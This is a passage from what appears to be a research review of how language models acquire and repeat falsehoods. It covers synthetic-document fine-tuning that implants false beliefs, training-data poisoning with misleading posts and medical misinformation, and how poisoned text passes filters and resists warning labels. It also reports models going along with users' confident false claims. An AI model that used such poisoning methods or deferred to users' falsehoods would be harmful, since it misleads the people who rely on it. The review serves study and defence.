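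Their theory explains why such errors occur even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A language model can judge answers by accepting any to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that its error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in judging, apart from some small corrections. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from a random wrong one, so it misjudges half the time. Its error rate in writing is then close to 100%, unless it declines to answer.

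This is also why the share of birthdays mentioned only once gives an estimate of the error rate. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new, and a model can only guess at a birthday it has never seen.

A model may also get a fact wrong after training on it. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) considers facts with ten equally likely answers. Each fact takes 3.32 bits to store, so a memory of 160 bits has room for 48. If a model spreads the same space over 96 facts, it has 1.67 bits for each, and the paper's formula implies that it will get at least 26% of them wrong. If it instead stored 48 perfectly and guessed the rest, it would get 45% wrong. Errors rose in this way when Wang and colleagues taught more and more invented facts to Qwen3-8B, an existing open model.

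Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that giving confident wrong answers, rather than forgetting, can be the best use of a model's limited memory. In their setting, the model must decide whether a statement is on a list of known facts, and false statements far outnumber true ones. One option is to recognise every fact but wrongly accept a small share of the false statements. Accepting one false statement in 32 takes 5 bits per fact, and each further bit halves the share.

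With 5 bits per person, the model would accept about 11 of the 364 wrong birthdays for each person. Reducing this to one wrong date takes 8.5 bits, the same as storing the birthday. Guo and Li prove that a model trained to estimate how likely each statement is to be true does best, for a given amount of memory, by being confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods. Small transformers they trained from scratch on random strings behaved this way.

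These errors need different remedies from coherent ones. A database of birthdays would fix them, as would answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also mention methods that detect errors by asking related questions and looking for inconsistent answers. Those methods should work well for birthdays, where guesses often change between attempts, but badly for a false rule, which gives the same wrong answer each time and whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. Kalai and colleagues don't cover such cases in detail. They class conspiracy theories as "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat them formally.

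Memory limits could also favour a false rule indirectly. Wang and colleagues note that structure lets one stored fact answer many questions. A false rule also answers many questions, so a model with little memory might keep the rule and lose the individual facts that contradict it. None of these studies has tested a false rule in combination with limited memory.

### How a model can learn to mark statements as true

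A model can contain information about whether a statement is true even if it repeats the false version. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. Several research groups have found that true statements tend to lie on one side of a flat boundary in this space and false ones on the other. It isn't obvious why a model that only predicts text would arrange them this way.

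Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that language models learn to encode whether a statement is true because false statements tend to appear together. A writer who says that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

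Their evidence for this from real text is weak. In a collection of 2,913 articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a company did not go bankrupt contains a "false" event.

In the toy model, each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In most examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The model can predict the second attribute better by inferring from the first whether the example is true. This lowers its prediction loss by up to 1 bit per example if half the examples are true, but by only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

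Even this small benefit was enough for the model to learn to separate true examples from false ones. In the main experiment, where 99% of examples were true, the model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training and then predicted them with near certainty in both true and false examples. True and false examples separated inside the model only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model stopped being confident about the second attribute when the first was wrong.

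The toy model has a single attention layer, which makes it possible to see how it does this:

1. When it reads "France", it recalls "Paris".
2. When it reads the attribute that follows, it adds a signal with the opposite sign.
3. If the attribute is Paris, the two signals largely cancel. If it is Rome, they don't, and the total is larger.
4. The next step, normalisation, rescales every total to the same size. This magnifies whatever is left after a cancellation, including the prediction for the next attribute.

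So a true statement makes the model more confident in what it has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the normalisation step, no flat boundary in this model separates true from false. They also found that small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on simple English sentences about real people and places, memorised first and separated true from false later.

They also tested Llama-3-8B, a Meta model trained on ordinary text. When false sentences preceded a question about which language someone speaks, the probability of the correct answer was less than a quarter of what it was after true ones. Pushing the model's internal representation towards the "true" side raised this probability, even after false sentences. This fits the idea that the model uses the distinction between true and false when it predicts, but it doesn't show that the distinction arose in the same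 way as in the toy model.

False attributes in the toy model are random errors. In real text, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, false versions of a claim follow a pattern. Suppose that each subject had one standard wrong attribute, and that writers who placed Paris in Japan also placed Lyon there. A model could then save bits by learning both sets of attributes and inferring which one a writer was using. It would distinguish the two kinds of writer internally, but it could not determine from the text which kind was right.

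Frequency would probably determine which answer counts as true, since "true" in the toy model only means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most examples about France gave its capital as Rome, the model would memorise Rome, and Paris would be on the false side of the boundary.

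## What happens when false documents are added to a model's training

Krestnikov trained models on one artificial corpus and nothing else. In a commercial model's training data, a false account appears alongside a vast amount of other text, some of which contradicts it. Researchers can imitate this by taking a model already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on false documents in ordinary language. They then compare its answers with those of the same model trained instead on true documents or unrelated text.

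### Three measures of belief depth

A model that repeats a false sentence may have learned little more than the sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) therefore measured belief depth, which is how closely a false fact taught to a model behaves like the facts it learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it (generality), whether it sticks to the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether it represents the fact internally the way it represents true ones. "Belief" here is shorthand for these three properties and doesn't imply that the model has convictions.

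Researchers chose 24 false facts. For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training contained something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

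The third measure used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. A stricter probe, used on a smaller Llama model, tested for any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge.

The results depended mainly on how plausible the false fact was to begin with:

| Class of false fact | Example | Result |
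|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The model used and defended it, and the stricter probe never detected it |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The model used and defended it, and the stricter probe missed three facts out of five |
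| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The model mostly used and defended it, but the stricter probe usually detected it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used it less and often gave it up under challenge, and the stricter probe usually detected it |

The first row is the least informative, because the original model already rated many of these false events as likely. Detection of false claims by the stricter probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, since the probe may have picked up quirks of the artificial documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often.

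The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seemed to keep both a false and a correct account, as some physics students do.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well training would implant each false fact. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

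Across several model families, larger models learned the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, because a model that started from a false fact rarely rejected it later in its reasoning.

The same training can damage a model's knowledge of other things. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, applied these measures to new facts and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They found that training on documents about a single false fact made the model worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The model still recognized other false statements as false, judging by how often words such as "wrong" appeared in its internal activity.

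### Which documents teach a false fact best

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents and found that a false fact took hold better when the documents agreed with each other and stated it directly. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, fictional ones or none made no clear difference. The models apparently did not discount claims from unknown sources, so developers can't rely on training to make models do so.

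Rewriting the false documents in everyday rather than technical language weakened their effect on the model on some tests. This is slight evidence against the idea that simple wording helps a model learn a falsehood, but it is hard to interpret because the rewriting often made the documents vaguer too.

When the number of documents was held at 40,000, using more kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how often the model applied the false claim to related tasks. Models may pick up conspiracy theories and folk science in the same way, since people retell them in many settings, from news comments to family stories.

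A false claim also seems more likely to displace the truth inside a model when it comes with a coherent story. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 recent news events and changed the outcome of each. One set of training answers only asserted the false outcome, while another described a world in which it had happened, including the consequences. Models trained on either set gave the false outcome when asked, but those trained on the story were less likely to keep representing the true outcome internally.

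The bare assertions also led models to give more harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Across the 12 facts, such answers became more common as models more often asserted a falsehood while still representing the truth, with a correlation of 0.96. The story produced fewer of these answers than the bare assertions did on 11 of the 12 facts. A false account that a model absorbs fully may therefore be harder to notice, because the model's other behaviour changes less.

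Ordinary safety filters would not have caught either set. Llama Guard, a classifier that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it and a second filter flagged 76% to 99% of datasets with openly bad medical or financial advice. A false account of a news event isn't obviously harmful, so filters that screen for harm tend to miss it. A measure based on the original model's internal activity did respond to the false-fact datasets, but it depends on that model having already learned the truth, so it would be of little use against a misconception the model had learned instead.

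### Labelling documents as false

Labelling false documents did not reliably stop a model from believing them in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model easily recognised that the labelled documents were untrustworthy, so it could understand the label but did not apply it while learning.

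This is a serious weakness because developers need labels most for plausible falsehoods. Models are already fairly resistant to implausible ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

One kind of label did work, an instruction at the start of each training conversation telling the model that a set of facts was false and that it must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed this instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false facts. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, and someone would still have to identify the false claims before writing it.

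Apart from the notice, these labelled documents asserted the falsehood throughout. A good fact-check argues against the claim and gives the correct account, so it may have a different effect.

### The bushfire posts

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested what a model learns from posts like those that appeared on Facebook during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. These posts blamed arsonists for the fires and said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 of them. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

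The researchers used a Qwen model, which the paper's appendix identifies as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one version on misleading posts, another on corrected versions of the same posts, and a third on neutral text. The misleading passages made up less than 2% of the training text. The researchers trained each version three times and gave every model 12 requests, such as writing a summary or a public briefing about the fires. Ten didn't mention arson, and none contained the false claim.

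Models trained on the misleading posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36, and those trained on corrected posts in 3 of 36. Thirteen of the 15 claims came in reply to requests that didn't mention arson. Briefings were affected most. Seven of nine contained the claim after training on the misleading posts, compared with none after training on either of the other versions. The exact rate is uncertain because the three repetitions produced 5, 2 and 8 claims out of 12, but neither comparison version produced more than 1 out of 12 in any repetition.

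The model often repeated the false story with a different number of arrests. Only seven of the 15 false answers said 183, while others said 13, 18 or 133. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed the other eight.

Models trained on the corrected posts learned the right relationship much better than the right number. They often wrote that police had charged 14 people, and they gave a wrong count in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the misleading posts (17 of 36). But they seldom repeated the arson claim, although their training text discussed the same subject. Correcting the text itself therefore looks more promising than putting a warning above it, at least for a claim like this one.

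### Separating the number from the wording

The misleading posts changed both the number of people and what had happened to them. Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that changed only one of these at a time, and trained three models on each combination. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Wording in the passages | Number in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
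|---|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0 | 5 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 | 5 |

The false relationship came entirely from the wording. Models that read "24 people" and "arrested for arson" learned the story without seeing an inflated figure. The original 12 requests gave a similar result. Arrest claims appeared in 14 and 16 of 36 answers after training on the arrest wording, and in none after training on the other wording.

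"Arrested for arson" is shorter than the accurate wording, "charged over alleged deliberately lit fires", and implies a single cause for the disaster. Models apparently did not learn it more readily, which suggests that its simplicity gave it no advantage. Models that read the accurate wording described people as charged in six to eight answers out of 12, and the figure for the arrest wording was seven or eight. The comparison is rough because there were few answers, and the phrases may have differed in plausibility as well as length. The full accurate statement, including the right number and the fact that the charges were unproven, was much harder to learn. Even models whose passages were entirely accurate gave it in only one of 12 answers.

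### When the answer is right and the decision is wrong

A false fact can also affect decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu asked the bushfire models how many people faced charges for deliberately lighting fires, and compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training went on, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but the number of comparisons that came out wrong rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds and so just as misleading.

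The posts caused only part of this error. Models trained on neutral text ended on the wrong side 68 times out of 96, and those trained on corrected posts did so 48 times. None ended up giving 24.

Tian and Rizoiu devised a game called Guess the Capital to study the gap between answers and decisions more precisely. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", along with some true statements about the same countries. In the game, a simple program has to pick the capital of a given country from eight cards, each with the name of a city. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a certain group of four cities, and then picks the card that best fits the answers. The program always follows the same rule, so its choice can change only if the model's answers change.

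When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average, but their answers in the game led to it much less often. For example, Qwen3.5-9B preferred it in 99.6% of direct comparisons, but the program chose it in only 2.7% of games, compared with 0.3% after truthful training. The false statements followed a few fixed sentence patterns, which may be why the models learned the sentences better than how to use the fact. Slocum and colleagues found the same difference when their documents lacked variety.

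False training also caused errors with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's answers led the program to the right city in 88.1% of games after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. Choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so most of the additional errors were other cities. This can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, since together they can lead the program to Madrid.

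The direct questions could also make a model look better than it was. In a test with fewer false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. The models still ranked the true capital first in those cases, but their preference for it had shrunk to almost nothing.

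Auditors who only ask the model for the fact can therefore overestimate a false fact's influence or miss it altogether. They need to test decisions as well as answers, and to compare the results with those of a model that has had the same amount of truthful training. Without that comparison, they could blame false documents for damage that any further training would cause. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points after training on false capitals and 4.1 after training on true ones.

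### Repairing a model with true statements

Removing false statements from later training did not undo their effect. In one experiment, a model named false capitals in 121 of 165 answers. After 2,048 more training steps without any statements about the affected countries, it named false capitals in 146 of 165.

Training on the correct statements corrected the models' direct answers but sometimes made their decisions worse. In models where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, this training raised the preference for the true capital to at least 96.4%. But the models then led the program to the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking at random. Models that had never seen the false statements led it to the right card in 88.4% of games after the same training.

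The correction changed the facts a second time, and this seems to have damaged the models' ability to use what they had learned about capitals. Before it, these models had led the program to the right card in more than 80% of games. Afterwards they answered the yes-or-no questions almost at random. The program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models still held the false capitals. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually would in text from the web, accuracy after correction fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

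Giving the model the correct information in the prompt is a simpler remedy and needs no training. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, the models trained on misleading posts no longer mentioned arson arrests in any of their 12 answers, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

### What survives data curation and instruction tuning

All of these experiments put the false text directly into training. False text on the web must first pass the filters that developers use to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that about 5.5% of the false or biased text captured by a web crawl passed the filters of one open training dataset. After allowing for losses at every earlier stage, they estimated the chance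 of inclusion at about 0.13%.

Ordinary text of the same kind passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, not significantly different from the rate for the false text, so the filters did not remove the latter for being false. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived this step.

Later training weakens the effect of documents added earlier. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then applied instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, which contained none of these claims. With the largest amount of biased text, the preferences of all five models shifted by about 19 to 21 points before instruction tuning. Afterwards, the smallest model, with 65 million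 parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. With smaller amounts of biased text, the largest model kept about a fifth of the shift.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Slocum and colleagues that larger models learn false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. But Slocum and colleagues added the false documents after instruction tuning, so no later training could weaken the effect. The order of training may matter more than model size. If so, false text in a late update would be riskier than the same text in pretraining. Graf and colleagues measured only which company a model preferred, and the capital experiments show that such a preference can recover while decisions remain impaired. The largest model Graf and colleagues tested is also very small by current standards.

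Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical information to a widely used training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, the false text made up 0.001% of the data and increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have detected the problem.

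Alber and colleagues also tested a remedy that checks the model's output against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. This should work for a claim such as "drug X treats disease Y", which a database can list. Such a database would be much harder to build for the causes of a bushfire or the motives of a government.

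Developers can also filter by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded websites on official lists of banned propaganda outlets. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted that text into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

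Filtering by source helps against manufactured doubt because it can remove a misleading selection of facts even when each sentence is true. Filtering by topic is much cruder. It removes accurate histories and rebuttals along with the propaganda, and may leave the model with little good Russian text about the war. The benchmarks Tilde used for its base model test grammar, reading and exam knowledge, so they can't show whether the filter made its answers about the war more accurate. No filter on training data can stop a chatbot from finding the same propaganda through a web search.

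### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows that a simple falsehood is easier to teach than a complicated one. No experiment in ordinary language appears to have compared the two at equal frequency and plausibility. The closest is probably Krestnikov's comparison of shorter and longer false rules, which used artificial arithmetic.

The falsehood and the truth have to be equally plausible, because plausibility had a large effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments and models can confuse it with truth. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on claims whose plausibility is misleading, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true. If a simple falsehood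 also sounds more likely than the truth, a model may learn it faster for that reason alone.

A suitable experiment could use an invented city with 12 tram breakdowns. In the simple account, one careless contractor caused all of them. In the complicated account, each breakdown had one of four causes, in no particular order. Naming one of four causes takes 2 bits, so specifying the causes of all 12 breakdowns takes 2 bits in the simple account and 24 in the complicated one.

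The researchers would keep only pairs of accounts to which the model gives equal probability in multiple-choice questions before training. They would write documents so that half of each training set supports one account and half the other, with the same length, reading level and variety. A few maintenance records, equally common in every set, would show which account was true. These records would support the contractor story in half of the runs and the list of separate causes in the other half.

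If the model chose the simple account equally often in both halves, its choice would depend on simplicity or some other feature of the story, not on the records. If it followed the records but made more mistakes when the truth was complicated, falsehoods would have a measurable advantage when they were simpler. The researchers could then test the model's decisions as well as its answers, and repeat the tests after instruction tuning.

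A third account, in which the four causes repeat in a fixed order, would help to show which sense of simplicity matters. It would have as many causes as the complicated account and be just as long, but a learner could predict each next cause. If models learned it as easily as the contractor story, the number of causes would matter little, and the danger would come from coherent errors of any kind. A model that had learned the order could also name the cause of a thirteenth breakdown that none of the documents mentioned.

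## Tests and audits of released models

Researchers who train a model themselves know which false documents it has read. With a released model they usually don't, because developers rarely publish all of the training text, and post-training has since changed how the model answers. A test can therefore show that a released model repeats a falsehood without showing why. There are at least four possible reasons, and each needs a different comparison:

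| Why a model might repeat a falsehood | A comparison that would test this |
|---|---|
| The false account is simpler than the true one | Simple and complicated falsehoods that people write equally often |
| People write the falsehood often | Common and rare falsehoods that are equally simple |
| The user seems to believe it | Neutral and leading questions about the same fact |
| A web search returned bad pages | The same question with and without search |

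The best-known tests don't make the first comparison, so what they reveal about simplicity comes from details that their designers included for other reasons.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They wanted to separate two kinds of model error. The first happens when a model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 1,241 × 123 wrong. Better training would help with that. The second is the imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. Better training on the same text should make such answers more likely.

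Lin and colleagues tried candidate questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 and then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score by always replying "No comment".

With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, so nearly two thirds of the model's truthful answers were uninformative.

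Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Small models had an unfair advantage because they gave more vague answers, which count as truthful. But the trend also appeared when the models had to choose between provided answers, where vagueness doesn't help.

Lin and colleagues checked whether odd phrasing was confusing the larger models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, although nobody had selected the questions to defeat them. These results suggest that many of the errors were imitation. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper about tasks on which larger models do worse, also classes these errors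 as unwanted imitation of training text. A model can imitate a falsehood because people often write it, even if the falsehood isn't simple.

### How newer models score

The trend has since reversed. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) compared more recent models in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* and found that the most capable ones often had the highest scores, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to human level. Scores seemed to improve with size even in models without post-training. Those models still scored well below post-trained models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training corrects many common misconceptions.

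Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) conclude in *HalluLens* that TruthfulQA no longer distinguishes models well because developers' training data now include it. They also find that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong.

In the multiple-choice version, several of the false options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was likely to be true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been relying on the pattern in the options.

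In the new version, too, surface features of an answer help predict whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative words they contain. Without seeing the questions, it sorted 68.9% of the answers correctly into true and false. The negation features contributed most to this accuracy, which fell to 58.2% without them. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones.

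This matters for attempts to find out what a model represents as true. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of nine small models, using TruthfulQA answers as examples of truth and falsehood. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs of answers in which the false one had the negation and hedging that usually mark a true one. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time. This rose to 45.0% after training on a version of TruthfulQA without the pairs whose wording most revealed the answer. The original classifier had apparently learned to recognise negation as well as, or instead of, truth.

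Recent TruthfulQA scores are hard to compare. Granite 3.3 8B, a small model, had the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, at 66.9%. In the same month, *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a list on the benchmark results site Wizwand, showed 81.9 for Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The two lists cover different models and may use different versions of the test. Formatting can also affect scores more than knowledge does. In *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku scored zero on 30 TruthfulQA questions because it wrote explanations where the scoring program expected single letters.

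### Whether TruthfulQA's falsehoods are simple

The false answers are worded slightly more simply than the true ones. They average 8.6 words, compared with 9.4 for the true answers, according to Namjoo and colleagues. A gap of less than one word is unlikely to explain much, particularly since words such as "no" account for some of it.

Many of the false answers involve more causes than the true ones. For example, the false answer to a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds is that watermelons grow in your stomach, and the true one is that the seeds pass through your digestive system. "Nothing" appears in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones. Many of these questions are about superstitions, where the truth is that an action has no special effect and the falsehood adds a cause that doesn't exist. If models favoured explanations with fewer causes, they should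 do well on these questions.

Superstitions may still be simple to predict. A model that has read about black cats and broken mirrors could learn the rule that certain acts bring bad luck and apply it to an act it has never read about. Other TruthfulQA questions, such as those about misquotations or people with similar names, have no such rule, and each error has to be learned separately. The overall score combines both kinds of question, so it can't show whether falsehoods that follow a rule are more persistent.

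Someone could test this by rating how simple each false answer is in each of the three senses and estimating how often it appears in a large public collection of text. If models gave simple false answers more often than complicated ones of the same frequency, that would be evidence that simplicity has an effect. Models trained on the same public text would be best for this test, because the frequencies would then be those in their training data.

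### Folk science and claims promoted by industry

TruthfulQA is too small to measure folk science well. Only nine of its 790 answer pairs are in the science category, so one answer changes a model's score there by 11 percentage points. Some of the 100 pairs classed as misconceptions may also concern folk science. None of the 37 categories is devoted to climate change or claims that an industry has promoted.

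The Force Concept Inventory, which physics teachers use, is a better test of intuitive mechanics. The wrong options in its multiple-choice questions reflect common misconceptions about force and motion. Colin West gave the test to two OpenAI models in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023). GPT-3.5 showed close to a minimal understanding of Newtonian mechanics, while GPT-4 came close to expert level, with a few notable exceptions.

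The folk answers to these questions are short and familiar, so the result for GPT-4 is evidence that a capable model can avoid them. However, the questions are worded like an exam, which may prompt a model to use textbook physics. In a stricter test, the same problem would appear in a story about someone pushing a sofa, and the model would have to say what happens next. If the model used Newton's laws in the exam and impetus theory in the story, it would have kept both accounts, as many students seem to.

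Manufactured doubt needs a different kind of test, because a model that correctly labels every statement about smoking as true or false might still be misled by a biased selection of them. Researchers could give a model six reassuring studies out of 20 and say that the manufacturer supplied them. A good answer would include a question about the other 14, or at least give the six less weight. Repeating the test with the same six studies but no mention of the manufacturer would show how much the source affects the model's answer.

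### Agreement with conspiracy statements

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave four open language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiracy belief in people. The models were Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B. Each prompt contained one of 126 statements, and the model gave a score from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) before explaining the score.

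The models' average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence. They were about neutral on statements that secret groups have power, and disagreed with statements about aliens and UFOs (2.2). Qwen3 was the most sceptical.

Agreeing with some of these statements is reasonable. One says that many very important things happen that the public never hears about, which is hard to deny. People in an earlier study averaged 4.10 on it, after conversion to the same scale, and the models averaged 3.9. People and models differed most clearly on a statement that events which seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities. People averaged 2.88 and the models 3.8, though with a wide margin of error.

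That statement is the most relevant to simplicity, since it replaces many separate causes with a single hidden one. The models' higher score could mean that they favour unifying explanations, or that they tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The questionnaire included control statements about open-minded thinking, such as willingness to consider other opinions, and the models moderately agreed with those as well. People who are more open-minded tend to believe less in conspiracies.

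A general tendency to agree could explain at most part of both results, because the models rejected the UFO statements and were neutral on a set of deliberately odd ones. They may have agreed with statements vague enough to be partly true. Corso and colleagues suggest that developers train models more to reject specific conspiracy theories than to reject general suspicion.

The scores also may not represent the models' own opinions. Corso and colleagues generally asked a model to predict how a person would answer, and a model can predict that most people distrust politicians without distrusting them itself. When the researchers added a list of conspiracy beliefs to the prompt, average scores rose above 4.5, which mostly shows that models follow such instructions.

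*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whole passages instead of single statements. The researchers asked six models, three of them open, to make passages sound more like journalism. Some passages came from conspiracy articles, and others contained false claims that fact-checkers had examined. The models were more likely to go along with the conspiracy passages than with the fact-checked claims. GPT-4o resisted most often when a passage accused someone of evil motives or dismissed contrary evidence, but it readily rewrote passages with other conspiratorial features.

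One such feature is treating chance events as part of a plan. An example in the dataset describes the collapse of two recently vaccinated cricketers and sarcastically calls it another coincidence. It implies the false claim that vaccination was the cause without stating it, so a model that checks each sentence may find nothing to correct. The example resembles manufactured doubt more than a simple falsehood.

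The comparison doesn't isolate simplicity, because the two sets of passages differ in length, style and subject. A model asked to rewrite a passage also has good reason to keep its meaning. Refusal partly reflects policy, and compliance doesn't show that the model would give the same account if asked what happened.

### Questions that assume something false

People often put a misconception into a question without noticing. Someone who asks why the full moon makes people sleep badly has assumed that it does, and a model may answer the "why" without correcting the assumption. Most tests can't distinguish a model that leaves a misconception uncorrected from one that shares it.

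*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and expressed each falsehood in five ways, giving 125 prompts for the model Minerva-7B. The model answered 29 of them wrongly, and these errors were concentrated in prompts that presupposed the falsehood instead of stating it. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true assumptions. Each falsehood was equally simple and common however it was phrased, so the difference in errors between phrasings must come from the wording.

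The user's tone also affects whether models correct false claims. *Phare* (2025) describes a benchmark by the company Giskard that tests whether models correct conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and common misconceptions. According to Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, models corrected false claims up to 15% less often when the user sounded very confident, for example by writing "I'm 100% sure that". Claims attributed to a teacher had a similar effect. In December 2025, Giskard added that newer models were not consistently better at resisting misinformation. Giskard sells testing services for AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about such failures. However, other researchers have also found that models tend to agree with users.

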